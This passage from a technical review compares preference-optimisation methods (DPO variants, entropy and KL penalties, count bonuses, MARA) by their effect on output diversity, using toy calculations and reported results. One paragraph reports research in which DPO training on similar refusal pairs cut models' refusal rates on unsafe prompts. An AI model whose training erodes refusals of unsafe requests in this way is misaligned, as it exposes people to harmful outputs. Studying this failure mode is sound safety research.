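| Answer pushed down | Chance of drawing it | "seven" | "nine" | "two" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.90 |
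| "seven" | 60% | 0.438 | 0.441 | 0.120 | 0.98 |
| "nine" | 30% | 0.808 | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.62 |
| "two" | 10% | 0.710 | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.69 |

Probability spreads out only when the update pushes down the dominant answer. Pushing down "two" also lowers "nine", which the update did not target, and "seven" gains all the probability they lose. The mean entropy, weighted by the chance of each draw, is 0.84, so the policy becomes less varied on average even though the most likely draw makes it more varied. For very small steps the average change is close to zero, as the bonus gradient at the start of a round suggests.

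Samples from the previous iterate therefore give some protection, because they are usually still likely under the policy, whereas text from another model or an old dataset may be very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative". The loss on such a pair is already small, but training still pushes the rejected response's probability down too strongly.

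The protection weakens during a round. A response that was likely at the start becomes rarer as training pushes it down, and may eventually become an easy negative. DPO's push fades as the model separates the two responses in a pair, though not always fast enough, while the bonus keeps the same weight. This problem is probably worse for XPO's main algorithm than for SELM, because XPO continues to push down the initial model's responses after several rounds have made them rare. SELM can have the problem too, since its pairs can include dataset responses written by other models.

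### When the two responses are too similar

A related problem, likelihood displacement, affects even fresh samples. The preferred response becomes less probable although the preference loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem and calls it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

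Their simplest experiments used one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. The model scores each token using a vector, and their explanation is that training raises the scores of tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, their shared meaning largely cancels in that difference, and an unrelated or opposite token may match what remains.

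For longer responses, they derive a similarity score,

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²,

where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and the rejected response. They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on subsets of 512. The most similar pairs caused severe displacement, while the least similar ones made preferred responses more probable. Edit distance, a measure of how much the wording differs, did not predict the effect.

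Sampling both responses from the model itself doesn't prevent this. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt and trained the model to prefer refusals. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell similarly when they trained only on pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals.

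Displacement does not necessarily reduce diversity. A model that refuses less often might write more varied text, and Razin and colleagues note that it is hard to say in general which responses gain probability. But displacement and loss of diversity could reinforce each other in iterative training. As a policy narrows, its samples become more alike, and preference pairs with similar responses cause more displacement in the next round. None of these experiments tested this feedback loop or included an exploration bonus.

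The similarity result matters for how the bonus is applied, because when two responses share most of their content, lowering the probability of the rejected one is likely to lower the probability of the preferred one too. Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses. This should work best when the two responses differ in substance, and worst in late rounds when the policy has already begun to repeat itself.

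## Which other changes preserve diversity, and how do they compare?

With exact rewards, neither changing the KL coefficient nor adding the previous-iterate bonus stably evens out the odds between the two correct answers, "seven" and "two", which start at 6 to 1. Methods that target diversity more directly either change those odds or preserve them while making "two" less likely to disappear during training.

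### An entropy bonus flattens all the odds

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability. With weight τ, reference model p and new policy q, the objective becomes

maximise E_{y~q}[r(y)] − β·KL(q‖p) + τ·H(q).

Both of the added terms contain log q, so the objective equals E_{y~q}[r + β·log p − (β+τ)·log q]. Apart from a constant, this is −(β+τ) times the divergence from q to a fixed distribution, and the best policy is that distribution:

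q ∝ p^{β/(β+τ)}·exp(r/(β+τ)).

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same solution. If two responses have equal rewards, the new odds between them are the old odds raised to the power β/(β+τ). Old odds of 6 to 1 become √6, or about 2.45 to 1, when τ = β, and about 1.57 to 1 when τ = 3β. As τ grows, the rarer response becomes almost as likely as the more common one, but never more likely.

The bonus doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so "nine" gains too.

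| Setting | "seven" | "nine" | "two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, no entropy bonus | 0.706 | 0.176 | 0.118 |
| β = 1, τ = 1 | 0.524 | 0.262 | 0.214 |
| β = 0.5, τ = 0.5 | 0.568 | 0.201 | 0.232 |

In the last row, β + τ is still 1, so the reward has the same weight as it did without the bonus, and most of the increase in "nine" disappears.

This problem is worse for free text, because there are so many possible bad responses. Suppose the reference model also writes a million different nonsense strings, with a combined probability of 0.1% and a reward of 0. At β = τ = 1, the exact solution would raise their combined probability to about 94%. The judge would have to score them roughly 15 points below "nine" to keep it at 1%.

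### Entropy bonuses in DPO

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, and Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the bonus into DPO by changing one coefficient. In the notation used here, the loss for a pair is

−log σ( (β+τ)·log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − β·log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

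Whatever τ is, a single pair's update still raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, but τ changes how much each pair counts. When training starts from the reference model, the expression inside σ starts at τ·log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) instead of zero. With τ = 0.1, a winner whose log-probability is 20 below the loser's starts with a weight of 0.88, and one whose log-probability is 20 above starts with 0.12. The loss therefore gives more weight to pairs whose winner is less likely than the loser under the reference model. Long responses tend to have low log-probabilities, so the loss may also favour long winners.

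This loss never samples from the policy, so nonsense strings gain probability only through generalisation from the ranked responses. That may be why the method works better in practice than the exact solution would lead one to expect.

Slocum and colleagues describe 1 + τ/β as a global temperature. The usual sampling temperature flattens the distribution over each next token, and the resulting errors accumulate over a long response. A global temperature flattens the distribution over whole responses without changing their ranking. In their example, a DPO-trained model kept reusing one name when asked for short stories about a doctor. Raising its sampling temperature to 1.4 produced non-words, while a model trained at a global temperature of 2 wrote varied, mostly fluent stories.

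Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with global temperatures from 1 to 11 and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. The resulting models had a better trade-off than DPO sampled at a higher temperature in all nine combinations, and beat every sampling method tested in six. On mathematics problems, plain DPO was best at easy and medium difficulty. On the hard GSM8K problems, the entropy-trained model led DPO by 10% with 128 attempts and needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result. The hard problems were part of a sample of 200, so that lead may come from a small number of problems.

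One paper blames the KL penalty for lost diversity because the penalty turns a modest majority preference into near-certainty. If 80% of raters prefer one of two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, the exact solution at β = 0.1 produces that response 99.9999% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but the paper goes too far in saying that the same would happen to two synonyms about which nobody has a strong preference. An exactly even split leaves the reference model's odds unchanged, and a 55–45 split multiplies them by 7.4 at the same β. A larger β would also reduce the amplification, but it would hold the policy closer to the reference model. The entropy bonus allows these two effects to be adjusted separately.

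When β + τ = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split, apart from a weak influence from the reference model. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with β + τ below 1. They suggest that noise is one reason, since raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in their dataset and exaggerating the majority view filters out some of the errors.

Omura and colleagues mostly recommend the opposite change. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with values of 1 + τ/β from 0.8 to 1.2. At 1.2, which would reduce odds of 6 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, entropy rose from DPO's 1.32 to 1.72 and distinct-2 from 0.633 to 0.690. But the benchmark gains came from values slightly below 1, where τ is negative and the odds widen. At 0.9, the GSM8K score was 28.8 against DPO's 26.4, though the standard deviation over three seeds was about 2. They argue that a sharper model can be sampled at a higher temperature,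 and so can produce more varied output at the same accuracy. A value of 1.1 helped on the programming test HumanEval only with more than 100 attempts per problem.

### Does the direction of the KL penalty decide diversity?

A second proposal is to penalise KL(π_ref‖π) in place of KL(π‖π_ref). This is the divergence that SELM rewards, with the sign reversed. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, made it available in DPO. Their method, f-DPO, accepts a family of divergences E_{y~π_ref}[f(π/π_ref)], and the reward that a policy implies becomes

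r(y) = β·f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant.

Since f′ is strictly increasing for every divergence the formula covers, answers with equal rewards must have equal ratios π/π_ref, so the odds of "seven" to "two" stay at 6 to 1 for the whole family. GX-Chen and colleagues make the same observation for the two KL directions, and it is a large part of their case against the belief that KL(π_ref‖π) preserves variety because it is mass-covering. They argue that a language model is flexible enough to come close to the exact solution, which depends on the reward, the reference model and β, so the mass-covering label is a poor guide to that solution.

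Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on a dialogue dataset and sampled 25 responses per prompt. Replacing KL(π‖π_ref) with KL(π_ref‖π) raised distinct-2, a measure of diversity, from 0.151 to 0.210, but lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 54.3%. If that accuracy is the share of preference pairs ranked correctly, chance would be 50%, so the second model may be more varied mainly because it learned less. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two KL directions, kept nearly all the accuracy (66.8%) but raised distinct-2 only to 0.159.

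The form of the loss may explain why learning suffered. For KL(π_ref‖π), f′(u) = −1/u, so raising the probability of the chosen response adds at most β to the margin between the pair, however large the increase. Making the rejected response 50 times less probable adds 49β. Training can therefore reduce the loss much more by suppressing rejected responses than by promoting chosen ones. This may also explain why the same change of penalty cut DPO's win rate so sharply in the GEB retest.

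The two directions differ when rewards are unequal. Suppose the judge unfairly scores "two" 0.1 below "seven". The final odds of "seven" over "two", calculated from the exact solutions, are as follows.

| Coefficient | Penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) | Penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 16 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| β = 0.01 | 132,000 to 1 | 105 to 1 |

At β = 0.1 the direction hardly matters. At β = 0.01 it decides whether anyone will ever see "two" again.

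Whether a policy with a ratio of 132,000 to 1 has collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the usual KL penalty prevents collapse, meaning that every response the reference model can produce keeps some probability. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward response to have a high probability. With β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses that are equally likely under the reference model makes one about 10^43 times as likely as the other, which meets the first requirement but not the second. Adding an entropy bonus with τ = β would still leave a ratio of about 10^21.

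The direction of the KL penalty can also matter a good deal in a real run, before training has finished, even though both exact solutions have the same odds. In the earlier example, where the probability of "two" had fallen to 0.1%, the usual penalty raised its logit by only 0.005β. A penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) would raise it by 0.099β, about 20 times as much, because its samples come from the reference model, which still produces "two" a tenth of the time.

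GX-Chen and colleagues have softened their position slightly. In their 2025 preprint, they said that coverage depends primarily on factors other than the type of KL. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they list the type of regulariser among the factors that jointly define the solution, and say that both KL directions "tend to" favour a single high-reward region.

### Rehearsing what the initial model could already do

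In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built DPH-RL, a reinforcement learning method based on the reversed penalty. It first samples eight answers per prompt from the initial model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompts with at least six correct answers go into a "near-perfect" set. Training on those prompts ignores the reward and only minimises a divergence from the initial model, estimated from a stored correct answer. On all other prompts, training maximises the reward with no penalty.

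The KL(π_ref‖π) version of the penalty amounts to supervised training on old correct answers, which is why Li, Zhou and colleagues compare it to experience replay. If the prime-number prompt were in the near-perfect set, the stored answer would be "seven" with probability 6/7. The method would then preserve the 6-to-1 odds only on average, over many similar prompts.

The Llama model was trained to write database queries for the Bird dataset, then tested on Bird, on a second query dataset called Spider, and on mathematics. The last column shows the average pass@k over six mathematics tests, with k between 8 and 64.

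| Method | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, KL(π_ref‖π) | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird itself, the two KL directions perform about the same. DPH-RL's advantage is on tasks it was not trained on, where it prevents most of the forgetting. None of the trained models in the table matches the initial model's pass@16 on either query dataset.

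When Li, Zhou and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the Llama model's average fell from 55.1 before training to 51.8 with GRPO and 54.4 with the KL(π_ref‖π) version. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose from 65.4 before training to 67.7 with GRPO and 70.4 with the KL(π_ref‖π) version.

These experiments change more than the direction of the KL penalty. DPH-RL also applies the penalty only to selected prompts, drops the reward on those prompts and rehearses only correct answers, whereas the ordinary KL baseline presumably applies its penalty to all prompts. Rehearsing the same answers under both directions would isolate the effect of direction.

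The results depend on which prompts are penalised. With the Jensen-Shannon version, applying both the reward and the penalty to every prompt raised pass@16 on Bird to 76.6, above the initial model, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4. Penalising only the 8% of prompts that the model had solved eight times out of eight kept most of the pass@16 benefit, at 73.5, with a higher single-answer accuracy of 61.4.

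### Counting what the model has already tried

SELM treats a response as familiar if the previous iterate was likely to write it. A count-based bonus asks how often the response has occurred in the collected data. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, add

α·E_{y~π}[ 1/√(N(x,y) + λ) ]

to the DPO objective, where N is the count and λ a small constant. They call the method COPO.

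Suppose 100 earlier samples contained "seven" 60 times, "nine" 30 times and "two" 10 times. Ignoring λ, the count bonuses are 0.13, 0.18 and 0.32. At the start of a round, the average pushes on the three logits are −0.021α, +0.006α and +0.015α, whereas SELM's average push is zero. The count bonus therefore favours "two" immediately. It also slightly favours "nine" until the preference loss outweighs this push.

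Under an explicit KL penalty with a fixed reference, these bonuses would make "seven" and "two" equally likely at α = 9.6β, but only temporarily. After 10,000 samples in the same proportions, each bonus is a tenth as large and the odds are back up to 5 to 1. This suits exploration, since a well-tested answer no longer needs a bonus, but it doesn't preserve variety in the final model. However, COPO resets its reference every round, so an early shift can carry over.

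Exact counts don't help with language because almost no response occurs twice. Bai and colleagues instead estimate counts with a small network that takes as input a frozen language model's internal representation of the response. Each time a response appears, they attach a random list of +1s and −1s and train the network to predict it. For a response seen once, the network can learn the list exactly, so its squared outputs average 1. For a response seen m times with different lists, the best prediction is the mean of those lists, whose squared entries average 1/m. The average squared output therefore estimates the inverse count, and similar responses share counts because their representations are similar.

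The paper's theory starts from a confidence bound on a linear reward model, with regret growing as √T. The paper then equates that bound with the count bonus for a finite list of responses. But by the triangle inequality, the count bonus is in general only an upper limit on the original term, so the practical method is a looser form of optimism than the one analysed.

Bai and colleagues used the same starting models, data and ranking model as SELM. Their length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates are these.

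| Starting model and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, DPO | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 |
| Zephyr, SELM | 20.52 | 21.84 | 24.25 |
| Zephyr, COPO | 26.43 | 27.21 | 26.91 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 30.89 | 33.91 | 33.17 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SELM | 31.09 | 33.53 | 34.67 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, COPO | 33.68 | 34.30 | 35.54 |

COPO finished 4.7 points ahead of DPO on Zephyr, a larger lead than SELM, XPO or VPO achieved on this benchmark. The lead was already 5.9 points after round one, before training had used any response influenced by the bonus. The baseline scores also match those published with SELM in every digit, so they probably come from those earlier runs. On Llama-3, COPO with its bonus weight cut to a tenth still scored 32.89 after round one, 2.0 points above DPO. Some of the lead may therefore reflect differences between the two training set-ups.

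The scores measure quality, not variety. Bai and colleagues noticed that the Zephyr model's answers grew longer in the last round, and they suspect the bonus counts length as novelty.

### Paying more for rare good answers

For "two" to become as likely as "seven", its reward must be higher by β·ln 6. GX-Chen and colleagues propose paying exactly that. Their method, MARA, takes the responses in a batch whose reward exceeds a threshold and picks as an anchor, z, the one most probable under the reference model. Every other response y above the threshold then receives

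R(z) + β·log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

MARA's extra reward cancels the reference model's preference among good responses, so they all become equally likely. In the prime-number example at β = 1, the probabilities become 0.444 for "seven", 0.111 for "nine" and 0.444 for "two". Unlike the entropy bonus, MARA lowers the probability of the wrong answer while evening out the probabilities of the right ones.

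In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Under the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs across several values of β ended up giving only one of the answers. With MARA, many runs produced both answers about equally often and still learned the required format.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat. The number of functionally distinct answers was 3.88 with the ordinary method, 4.14 with MARA and KL(π‖π_ref), and 4.62 with MARA and KL(π_ref‖π), with standard errors of about 0.25. A separate reward model also scored both MARA versions higher than the ordinary method. However, their semantic diversity was 0.186 and 0.193, about the same as the ordinary method's 0.192 and below the untrained model's 0.220.

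That mixed result is consistent with how MARA works, because it evens out the probabilities of individual responses rather than ideas. An idea with many acceptable wordings therefore still gets a larger share of the total probability. MARA also relies entirely on the threshold to exclude bad responses. If the judge mistakenly scores a strange response above the threshold, it gets a larger supplement the stranger it is.

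*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the objective itself. Maximising average reward favours outcomes that are already common, and a KL penalty only counteracts this and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. If the gradient treats that probability as a constant, the policy converges to probabilities proportional to reward, so the ratio of "seven" to "two" becomes 1 to 1. Adding a KL penalty moves the probabilities part of the way back towards those of the reference model.

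Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and change which responses form the pairs. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, *Diverse Preference Optimization* and its variants select diverse chosen and rejected responses. Suppose a rule samples eight answers and pairs the rarest correct one, as the chosen response, with "nine" as the rejected one. "Two" would be chosen on 53% of prompts and "seven" on 41%, although "seven" is six times as common. If rarity is measured under the current policy, the rule corrects itself by favoring "seven" as soon as "seven" becomes the rarer answer. The rule requires extra sampling, since with four samples "two" would be chosen on only 23% of prompts.

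### The terms side by side

The table assumes one adjustable logit per answer and equal, exact rewards for "seven" and "two". The second column gives the average push on the logit of response k. In that column, p is the reference model, which for the bonus is the previous iterate, q is the current policy, and a bar marks an average over q.

| Change | Push on logit k | Odds of "seven" over "two", initially 6 to 1 | Evidence on diversity |
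|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) | −β·q_k·(log(q_k/p_k) − KL(q‖p)) | 6 to 1 for every β | A high β preserved variety on two tasks but blocked most learning on one |
| Previous-iterate bonus | α·(q_k − p_k) | No stable change; can drive a rare answer towards zero | Largely untested; the related GEB bonuses barely changed wording |
| Entropy bonus | −τ·q_k·(log q_k + H(q)) | 2.45 to 1 at τ = β | More variety for Slocum and colleagues and Omura and colleagues; quality falls if τ is too large |
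| Penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) | β·(p_k − q_k) | 6 to 1, with a strong pull back if "two" becomes rare | Better pass@k outside the training task for Li, Zhou and colleagues; much lower accuracy for Wang, Jiang and colleagues |
| Count-based bonus, b = 1/√(N+λ) | α·q_k·(b_k − b̄) | Below 6 to 1 while counts are low | Higher win rates for Bai and colleagues, which do not measure diversity |
| MARA, with extra reward s | q_k·(s_k − s̄) | 1 to 1 | Both answers kept in a two-answer task; mixed results in chat for GX-Chen and colleagues |
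| Reward divided by probability | r_k − q_k·Σr | 1 to 1 without a KL penalty | A theoretical argument that the objective itself causes collapse |
| Rare winners in pairs | No added term; changes which pairs DPO uses | Moves towards 1 to 1 if enough samples include "two" | The odds here are a calculation, not an experiment |
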